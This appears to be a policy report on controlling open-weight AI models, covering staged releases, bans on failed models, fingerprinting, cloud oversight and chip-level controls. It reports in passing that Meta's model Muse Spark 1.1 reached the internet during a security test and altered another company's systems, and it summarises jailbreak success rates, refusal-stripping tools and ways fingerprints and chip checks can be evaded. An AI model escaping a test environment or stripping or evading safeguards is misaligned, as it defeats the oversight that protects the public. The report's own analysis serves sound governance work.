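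Defences can offset the accumulation of risk. If defenders reduced the risk by 5 per cent between one release and the next, the total would stay almost level. But someone has to check that they have done so, and a moving threshold rises either way. A sensible compromise would be to compare each release with a baseline from a fixed date, and to raise that baseline only on evidence of better defences. Tse and colleagues suggest a weaker version of this, asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold.

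### GLM-5.3: a staged release

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners would examine it in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

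It is unclear whether the vetted partners got access first, as they do in the framework's account. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI published before the weights, lists the model as available through the API and subscriptions from $18 a month. The partners either had exclusive access only briefly or tested the model while paying customers were using it. eWeek reports that Z.AI kept the most sensitive exploit features for the partners, which would fit the second explanation.

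Z.AI published the GLM-5.3 weights on the evening of 28 August, after what it called two additional weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The DeepLearning.AI article adds that the company had by then released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. Holding back one model protects less if a related model with similar skills is already public, though the article doesn't report how good Flash is at hacking.

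The main model's licence lets anyone download the model, modify it and sell products based on it. Z.AI requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. These are large cloud companies, which are the least likely to attack anyone.

The model card gives benchmark scores and describes in detail how Z.AI obtained them, but it contains no results from the two-week evaluation. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* stresses that the reported capabilities are Z.AI's own claims and that no independent party has certified them. The news accounts do not name the security partners or explain whether they tried to modify the model. Tse and colleagues cite a Z.AI post from 14 August for their account of the release, but that post dates from the first day of the evaluation, so it can show only what the company planned,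 not how the evaluation went.

It is also unclear whether a bad result would have changed Z.AI's plans. Z.AI announced the length of the delay before the evaluation finished and then kept to it exactly. A developer would do this if the tests went well, but also if it had already decided to publish the weights regardless of the results.

Outsiders published their main findings only after the release:

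- CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. NIST, its parent agency, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.
- Anthropic tested how easily attackers could get around the model's refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never on Claude models with their safeguards in place.
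- In October, Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and had refused none of the offensive tasks. The firm tested the officially released version and had recorded no better result from an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and favours testing requirements for open models, so its finding deserves some caution, but Irregular's result supports it. eWeek reports that Z.AI had added safeguards to reject malicious requests. If so, they had little effect in these tests. Under the framework, Z.AI could then justify publishing the full weights only by arguing that the model's capabilities were tolerable without safeguards. The company may have had evidence for this, but has not included it on the model card.

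Two weeks was probably too short for a thorough outside test. GLM-5.2's weights were available from the day of its release, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later. Its results for GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after that model's weights. The American review's 30 days would have been enough if the review had covered open models and Z.AI had taken part.

A developer could also base the length of each stage on evidence. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed moving in steps from a monitored API to full open weights, taking each step only when the evidence supports it, according to SmarterX. Outsiders could check such a promise only if the company published in advance what evidence it would accept.

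### Gated downloads and vetted access

A developer can also stop at an intermediate stage and never publish the weights. Under vetted access, approved researchers study the model on computers the developer controls. They may see its internal activity and fine-tune it, but they cannot download the weights. With a gated download, approved applicants receive the weights and run the model themselves.

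| Route | Who holds the weights | Can the developer reverse it? | What users can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored API | Developer | Yes | Use the model, and fine-tune it if the developer allows |
| Vetted access | Developer | Yes | Study or modify the model under supervision |
| Gated download | Approved recipients | Only if every recipient cooperates | Run and modify the model privately |
| Open weights | Anyone | No | Run, modify and share the model, subject to the licence |

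A gated download can become as public as an open release if just one recipient leaks the weights or has their computers broken into, and this can't be undone. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights within a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18 per cent with 20 recipients and about 87 per cent with 200. Gating is therefore most useful for a small group over a short period, for example while defenders fix the flaws that the model has found.

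Vetted access avoids this problem and can still be productive. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. These defenders did not need the weights, but some users do, such as a hospital that must keep patient records on its own premises or a company that wants to be independent of the developer.

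A gated release stops being open once somebody can reject applicants, as when a committee selects recipients. A form that approves everyone automatically changes little. A developer that chooses its own examiners can leave out critics and competitors, who may be the most motivated to find faults. Having an independent body handle applications would reduce this problem. Özcan and colleagues would make the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety, so that a model could move from one release route to the next as the evidence improved.

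### Antitrust protection in return for open models

American policymakers can require testing before developers publish weights, or offer developers something in return for it. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, takes the second approach. The leading American developers want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate against security threats. Under the brief's proposal, a developer could claim this protection only if it released capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed an independent risk evaluation.

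The main aim is to compete with Chinese models. According to the brief, developers build on Qwen and DeepSeek partly because American open releases are irregular, so nobody can plan around the next one. Regular releases would let many companies host American models and push prices down towards the cost of computing. The arrangement also answers the charge of regulatory capture, because the largest companies would have to supply open models themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the Trump adviser David Sacks is among those making that charge.

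The protection could also benefit safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from joint testing and information sharing, even when these are clearly beneficial. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. Lawfare, a legal publication, suggests that they may have feared more regulatory scrutiny for working together on unreleased models. Open-weight models have to be tested before release, so legal protection for rivals that examine each other's unpublished models would help when testing is most useful.

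As a safety measure, though, the safe harbour has a large gap, because it binds only developers that want the protection. A company with no interest in cooperating with its rivals could publish any model without an evaluation, and so could a Chinese developer. The schedule also puts pressure on the evaluator, because failing a model would delay a release that other businesses were counting on. Developers could reduce this pressure by scheduling older models, whose capabilities are already widely available. But small increases can accumulate over a series of regular releases, so the evaluator would need a fixed baseline.

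Mandatory review would close the gap, at least for models released in the United States. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes an independent evaluation of every frontier model to decide whether it is safe before its public release. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested that an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight test models before release. Testing under his proposal would be voluntary at first, and binding rules might follow later.

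Meta's plans show why a review should not depend on whether a developer wants to publish the weights. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test the next version less rigorously. If anything, that version needs more rigorous testing, since Meta could correct the closed one after release.

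A mandatory review can still be weak. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate frontier models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release them if CAISI misses its deadline. The review would then constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. This compromise is tolerable for a closed model, because CAISI can finish its work after the launch and the developer can respond to the findings. For an open-weight model, a missed deadline has the same effect as a pass. A law could let a closed model launch when the deadline expires but require an open-weight model's weights to stay private until the evaluation is complete.

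That rule would need its own time limit, or an understaffed agency could delay open models indefinitely. It would also give closed developers an advantage of several weeks. The safe harbour could partly offset this by offering American companies antitrust protection for publishing the weights of models that pass. Compulsory testing of every highly capable model and the safe harbour would therefore work better together than either would alone.

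## Finding and restricting copies after release

Some open-weight models will be released without a review, and others will prove more dangerous than they appeared in testing. In either case, the remaining control lies with the companies that store copies, distribute them or rent out the computers that run them. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that governments should use these companies to ban any model that fails its safety assessment.

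### The case for a ban and the reply

MacCarthy holds that a mandatory review has no force unless models that fail it are banned. He argues that the ban could be enforced because even criminals have to download a model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all these companies. He expects some copies to survive underground, alongside stolen credit cards and illicit drugs, where ordinary companies would not want to look for them. He compares the ban with laws against copyright infringement and child abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and foreign users, and would rely on cooperation there, particularly with China.

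For the opposing view, he quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says weights are "shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

Peng is largely right that copies survive. But a ban could still affect more than the law-abiding, because many people who would misuse a model rely on someone else to make it easy to find and run.

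### From the upload to a private machine

Nobody has measured what share of total use happens in each place a copy can end up, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Where the copy is | Who could act | On what legal basis | Use this would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's page on a hosting platform | Developer or platform | Platform's terms, a copyright notice, or an EU order to the developer to withdraw the model | Most new downloads by casual users |
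| Re-uploads and compressed versions | Platforms and model registries | Platform's terms, or a new law against distributing a banned model | Most people who run small models at home |
| Peer-to-peer networks | Police or courts, against uploaders and sites that list links | A law against distribution | Few determined users |
| Commercial services that run the model | The company offering the service | Sanctions, or a new rule making hosts liable | Most business use |
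| Rented servers | Cloud provider | Provider's terms, or identity rules | Users who need rented hardware, if the provider knows what they run |
| Private machines | Police | A law against possession, and a warrant | Almost nobody |

Hugging Face has been the main global platform for sharing open weights since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, so it could cut off most casual downloads on its own. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that China has banned the platform, so it has less influence there. Developers in China can use ModelScope, a Chinese platform that an American order to remove a model would not reach.

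Copies of a released model soon spread beyond its original page. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, traced models that people had deliberately modified to remove refusals. Between January 2024 and March 2026 it identified 3,471 such models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions of them, an average of 2.4 for each original. Compression lets a model run on consumer hardware. The people who compress models are mostly different from those who remove the refusals, and the two groups do not appear to coordinate. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the compressed versions remain in other people's accounts and on Ollama, a separate registry where users can download and start a model with one command.

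The same study found that more than 1,000 accounts had removed refusals from models, and most had done so only once. But three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed versions. This suggests that a platform would find many more copies by watching a few such accounts than by pursuing each original.

Peer-to-peer sharing is harder to control. Users' computers send pieces of the model file directly to one another, so there is no central host that can be ordered to remove it. Even so, the largest models are too big for most people to run.

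The American testing framework does not let officials order the removal of a model that fails, but they have considered other ways to restrict Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* describes a possible executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures. Officials also drafted rules based on supply-chain powers and discussed adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign organisations. By November 2026 they had imposed none of these restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. All of these measures would restrict models by country of origin, whereas MacCarthy's ban would depend on a test result and would also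 cover American models.

Such a ban could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under American law and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to deal with notices about illegal content, but it would help only if another law made it illegal to distribute the model.

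### What happened to removed models

The best-documented removals concern sexual images of real people. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, which hosts image-generating models, announced a ban on models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. It deleted at least 50,000 models. Users organised on Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the known deletions. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could find the new copy by looking up the original name.

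Other studies give very different survival figures because they count different things. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, identified 23,947 image models on eight platforms that their makers advertised for prohibited or restricted uses. About 41 per cent had copies on more than one platform. About 12 per cent were still available through the site CivArchive after their original platform banned them. The paper gives this figure once as a share of all the models and once as a share of those on CivArchive, so the number still available could be about 2,900 or about 1,000.

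*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied models shared on the message board 4chan. Of those available through one archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original platform at least once but could still be downloaded. Because people were actively sharing these models, the sample probably overstates how often a typical deleted model survives. None of these figures measures whether fewer people used the models after their removal, which matters more to MacCarthy's argument than whether copies still exist.

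Language models have followed the same pattern. In 2024 Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 within hours because its researchers had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had already re-uploaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that users again shared alternative copies when Microsoft took down its Mage-Flow image models in July 2026. These cases support Peng's point about speed, since a ban that arrives even a day after publication will miss some copies.

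A developer can also use its licence to have altered versions removed. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Meta sent a legal notice to the makers of Heretic, a free program that strips a model's refusals, and that the project then deleted the altered Llama models from its own repositories. But anyone who has the program and a copy of Llama can make them again. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 newly stripped models per month until Heretic appeared in late 2025, and about 338 per month in the months that followed.

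Platforms have also been slow and inconsistent in applying their own rules. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that Hugging Face left some sexual deepfake models online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Transformer gave the company a list of web addresses, and it removed only some of the models, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face also deleted models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing rules on impersonation and political use, but 404 Media found that it kept similar models of Joe Biden.

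Models are hard to moderate partly because they can contain objectionable material and also be general tools, as Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. A moderator can judge whether an image breaks the rules by looking at it, but often cannot tell what a model does without running it. A platform could more easily enforce a ban on a named model that had failed an official test, because it would only have to recognise the model.

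### Recognising a copy

The simplest way to recognise a copy is by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, but changing even one weight changes the hash. A platform can therefore check each upload against a list of banned hashes with little computation and practically no false matches. 404 Media found the disguised Civitai models by entering their old hashes on the archivists' website, and Hugging Face could have used the same list to block them.

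Compression, however, changes the hash, and so does any fine-tuning. To catch altered copies, a platform needs a fingerprint, a feature of the model that survives such changes and identifies its base model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) requires a fingerprint to be robust, meaning that derivatives still resemble their base model, and unique, meaning that unrelated models do not.

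Some fingerprints compare the weights directly, and others compare the model's internal activity or its answers to chosen prompts. They have different weaknesses:

- **Weights.** Extensive further training can change the weights enough to hide a model's origin, and so can structured pruning, which removes whole parts of the network. *SELF* (2025), which proposes a weight-based method of its own, reports that earlier methods often fail after someone manipulates the weights or wrongly match unrelated models.
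- **Internal activity.** *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern inside a model when it refuses a harmful request. In tests on 76 derivatives, the method identified base models with high accuracy, and the pattern survived fine-tuning, merging and compression. It was vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training.
- **Answers.** Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts that make a base model consistently prefer certain words, then check whether a suspect model has the same preferences. They tested five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or compressed variants, and report a high detection rate with almost no false matches.

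The refusal fingerprint may fail on the derivatives that a regulator most wants to find, because people who strip a model's refusals often do so by suppressing the same internal pattern that the fingerprint depends on. Methods based on a model's answers have the further advantage that an investigator can use them on a commercial service without seeing its weights. *Stemma* (2026) warns that the signals these methods rely on can shift when a service changes its instructions to the model or adapts the model itself. It proposes probes that are less sensitive to these changes and reports more consistent results than existing methods.

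Developers of these fingerprints have mostly tested their own methods, so their results call for the same caution as early claims about tamper-resistant training.

Even a very accurate fingerprint would produce many false matches on a platform with three million models. Suppose that 1,000 of them derive from a banned model, that the test detects 95 per cent of these, and that it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

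correct matches = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false matches = 2,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 3,000

About three-quarters of the flagged models would be false positives. A platform could use such a test to decide which models to examine, but not to delete them automatically. False positives are a much smaller problem for a very large model, because few uploads are big enough to be ordinary fine-tuned versions of it.

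A fingerprint also shows only which base model a derivative came from. That may be enough if regulators have banned the base model. But if the base model is lawful and only versions without refusals are banned, the platform has to test how each derivative behaves. Alibaba's Qwen is the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and a match with Qwen is almost no help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

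Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark is something the developer deliberately adds before release. It can be a hidden signal in the weights or a statistical pattern in the text or images the model produces. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) notes that watermarks may reduce a model's performance and that later fine-tuning can damage them. Output watermarks are as easy to avoid as other labels on AI-generated material. Tse and colleagues still see some value in marking weights, because removing the mark takes effort and a surviving mark can help investigators trace misuse. Watermarks may be most useful in a gated download, where a developer could give each recipient a differently marked copy and identify who leaked one.

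### What a cloud provider can see

When a cloud company offers a model as a service, it chooses the model, loads the weights and bills customers for using it. The company knows which model each customer is using and can stop offering that model within a day.

A provider learns much less about a customer who rents a bare server. It knows the account holder's name and payment details, the type and number of processors, how long they run and how much data moves in and out. It does not normally look at the customer's files, and encryption can prevent it from reading them. A very large download followed by weeks of heavy processor use might suggest a frontier model, but the provider could not tell from this whether the model was banned or a permitted one of the same size.

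Identity checks, often called "know your customer" rules, provide only part of this information. Computer Sweden's *USA vill att molnjättarna listar sina utländska kunder* describes a January 2024 proposal that would have made American cloud companies disclose foreign customers' names and internet addresses. Such records can help investigators after an attack and deter people who do not want their names on file. They do not show what a customer runs, and a criminal can rent through a shell company, a reseller or a stolen account.

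The checks also have to be in place before an emergency. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its closed models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A cloud company that received a similar order about an open-weight model would have even less information, since it might not know which of its customers were running the model.

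Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to move from developers to distribution platforms and to the companies that deploy models. A platform can ask who is downloading a model, but that person can then pass it on to others unchecked. Checks on rented computing avoid this weakness because anyone who rents hardware must go to a provider, however they obtained the weights. A government could require customers who rent enough processors to run a frontier model to declare which model they use. Criminals could lie, but the declaration would give the provider clear grounds to investigate and close the account.

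### Whom a ban would reach

Large firms would mostly obey a ban. Hindustan Times reports that Airbnb told Reuters it runs the Chinese models it uses only through approved service providers based in the United States. An order to those providers would end that use almost immediately. Large firms are unlikely to attack anyone, so the direct safety benefit would come mainly from preventing accidents. The ban would also take customers away from a developer that published a model that had failed a test.

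Small firms have more reason than large ones to look for a way round a ban, because cheap models matter more to them and they have fewer lawyers to warn them against it. OpenAI strategist Dean Ball argued against making large American cloud companies too nervous to offer Chinese models, since this would "just drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. His warning applies less to a ban on only a few models that have failed a test, because a start-up would have lawful models of similar price to switch to.

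Individual criminals are the hardest test of Peng's claim that a ban restrains only people who obey the law. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used models that don't refuse requests, and judged a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began at about the time Ollama made these models easier to install, months before Heretic made them more plentiful. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, and those for 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

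This evidence rests on timing alone, and general interest in AI was also growing. But it suggests that convenience matters to people who misuse models, as MacCarthy's argument requires. A ban that removed a model from the main platforms and registries would probably deter many casual offenders. It would have less effect on small models, which run on a laptop and which many people have already saved.

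Organised groups can wait, pay and divide the work. One member can find a surviving copy while another rents servers abroad under a false name. A ban makes this slower and more expensive and creates records for investigators. But a group that succeeds can sell access through an underground service, which restores the model to individuals who could never run it themselves. Police can target that service much as they would any other criminal business, provided it operates in a country that cooperates.

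Restrictions after release would hardly affect **states**. An intelligence agency can copy the weights within an hour of release and run them on its own computers, which no platform or cloud company controls, so Peng's reply is entirely correct about states.

MacCarthy's comparison with copyright and child abuse material helps show what partial enforcement can achieve, though he gives no figures to support it. Copyright law has not ended piracy, but it keeps most businesses from openly using pirated goods. Removing child abuse material does some good even when copies remain, because every further viewing harms the victim again. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and routine hacking resemble this second case. The number of victims depends heavily on how many people can easily use the tools, so halving the number of offenders would prevent a great deal of harm.

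The comparison is weaker for a model that could help someone cause mass deaths. A ban that deterred nine out of ten would-be users would still reduce the chance of an attack, especially if the main concern was unskilled individuals. But the tenth would probably be more capable and determined than the rest, so the danger would fall by less than 90 per cent. Removing copies of such a model after publication is a poor substitute for keeping its weights private.

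## Computing hardware as a point of control

Anyone can copy a file of weights perfectly and at almost no cost, but the machines that run the largest models are scarce. A handful of companies make the chips, a server full of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. A government that cannot delete every copy of a dangerous model might still limit who can run it by controlling access to the machines.

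### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator has to load its weights into the fast memory attached to the chips. The amount needed is easy to estimate:

memory for the weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter stored at 8 bits takes one byte, and one stored at 4 bits takes half a byte. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters:

at 4 bits: 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

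at 8 bits: 2.8 trillion × 1 byte = 2.8 terabytes

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.13 terabytes of memory (141 gigabytes per chip), so even the 4-bit weights need two such servers.

The 8-bit version is hypothetical because Moonshot released the model at 4 bits (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card). The chipmaker AMD (2026) puts the actual file at 1.56 terabytes, which is more than the formula predicts because some parts of the model are stored at higher precision. The operator also needs memory for the text the model is processing.

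The newest servers have enough memory for all of this. AMD ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, which have about 2.5 terabytes of memory in total. Spheron, a cloud company, calculates in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* that eight Nvidia B300 chips are also enough, while eight of the slightly older B200 chips fall about 25 gigabytes short. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of a program for running models, lists two H200 servers as a working setup. Serving many customers takes more hardware. Moonshot reportedly recommends that companies hosting the model connect at least 64 chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips A Week*.

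Kimi K3's network contains 896 groups of parameters called experts, and it selects 16 of them for each token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4 per cent of the total. At 4 bits each, those would take up 52 gigabytes and fit on one chip. But AMD explains that all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Having few active parameters reduces the computation for each token, which makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but it does not reduce the memory needed. A user willing to accept much slower output could keep most of the experts in cheaper ordinary memory or on a disk.

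Smaller open models need far less memory. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models that ranges from 0.9 billion parameters, for mobile devices, to 375 billion. The table shows the formula's results for some of these models and for GLM-5.3, counting only the memory for the weights.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB (real file 1.56 TB) | Two H200 servers or one of the newest servers |
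| GLM-5.3 | About 750 billion | 375 GB | Three H200 chips |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 375 billion | 188 GB | Two H200 chips |
| K2-Horizon, 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One good consumer graphics card |
| K2-Horizon, smallest | 0.9 billion | 0.45 GB | A phone |

Retraining a whole model takes much more memory than running it, because the computer must also store corrections to every parameter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, which would fill 40 H200 servers. An attacker can avoid most of the extra memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Hardware is therefore a bigger obstacle to extensive retraining than to removing refusals.

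### The argument for governing chips instead of weights

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that governments should let model weights circulate and regulate the machines that run them. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where authorities can see less. Countries without large data centres would also lose one of their few routes to advanced AI under their own control. He compares weights with strong encryption, which the United States failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s because people could copy the code. He thinks rules could be enforced on chips because they are physical objects, and because Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

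Some of his evidence for this displacement counts against his remedy. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, but that network was evading a control on hardware. The example suggests that hardware rules would displace some activity too, although chips are still easier to control than files because moving thousands of them takes money, warehouses and false paperwork.

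Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

1. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing.
2. The most capable models would run only on registered installations, so that nobody could start an unauthorised copy.
3. Chips would report at regular intervals that they comply, and would lose some of their capability if they missed a report.

Under the first rule, regulators would learn that somebody was training a large model, which would help an agency test models before release. The rule would not detect people who remove safeguards, because that takes far too little computing power to reach any sensible threshold.

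The second rule would help a testing regime most, because an agency could make registration depend on passing a test. But it is hard to reconcile with open release, because people could download the weights but run them only where somebody had given permission. The rule would therefore restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes writes that his rules do not.

Gomes relies mainly on a proposal called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) to carry out such rules. Manufacturers would put a small supervisory processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip. It could confirm, for instance, that a training run had stayed below a certain size without revealing the model or the data. Chips without an internet connection could carry a licence that needs periodic renewal. Gomes also wants governments to fund trials, make commercial distributors liable for foreseeable harm, and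 loosen export restrictions for manufacturers that add certified safety features. An international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would oversee the system.

### Checks that exist and checks that people have proposed

The simplest hardware check establishes where a chip is. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a reply with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

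greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the real limit would be nearer 1,000 kilometres. An operator can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so only a quick reply is good evidence of the chip's location. To fake one, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it from a machine in the permitted country.

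Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Critics doubt that it would work on a large scale. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that operators could easily fake some other kinds of location data, such as a chip's self-reported position. Supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation concede in *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are easier to fool than hardware checks, but reply that a smuggler equipping a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good answer for large-scale smuggling, but someone who only wants to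 run one copy of Kimi K3 needs far fewer chips.

Attestation is a chip's signed report on its own state, for example that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, offers attestation for the company's two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for Hopper. The operator installs the software, which collects data on the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs.

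On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking software to prove to American auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be. The software can monitor chips but cannot switch them off, even if Nvidia finds that they were smuggled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

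The Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips exported from the United States. Inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip would satisfy the requirement, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply but never put it in writing. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that on 3 December the last of the congressional leaders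 whose approval the bill needed agreed to add it to the annual defence package, which Congress still has to pass.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | In use; Nvidia is making it compulsory for some foreign cloud providers | Which chips an operator has, and where |
| Attestation | Available on recent Nvidia chips | That a chip is genuine and its configuration intact |
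| Signal-based location check | Demonstrated; the Chip Security Act would accept it | That a chip is within a certain distance |
| American licence rule for data centres that serve restricted countries | In force since 19 November | Whether the data centre may receive advanced chips |
| Reports on what customers run | Proposal | Type of work, and possibly the model |
| Licence to operate a chip | Foster plans a bill for 2027 | Whether an authority has approved the chip's use |
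| FlexHEG | Proposal | Whether a use complies with agreed rules |

None of the measures already in use shows which model a chip is running. Attestation could in principle include the hash of the loaded weights, and a data centre could compare it with a list of tested models. But fine-tuning changes the hash, so every business that fine-tuned a model would have to register its own version.

### Rented, old and smuggled chips

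Most users can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100 chips the day after Moonshot published the weights. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, and the official guides did not list it as suitable. Hyperstack reports that the model was ready 11 minutes after its software started and that the servers cost $64 an hour. This was one test by a company that rents out such servers, but it suggests that a small criminal group could afford to run the model for a day, at about $1,500. It also shows that chips already in use around the world are powerful enough to run the model.

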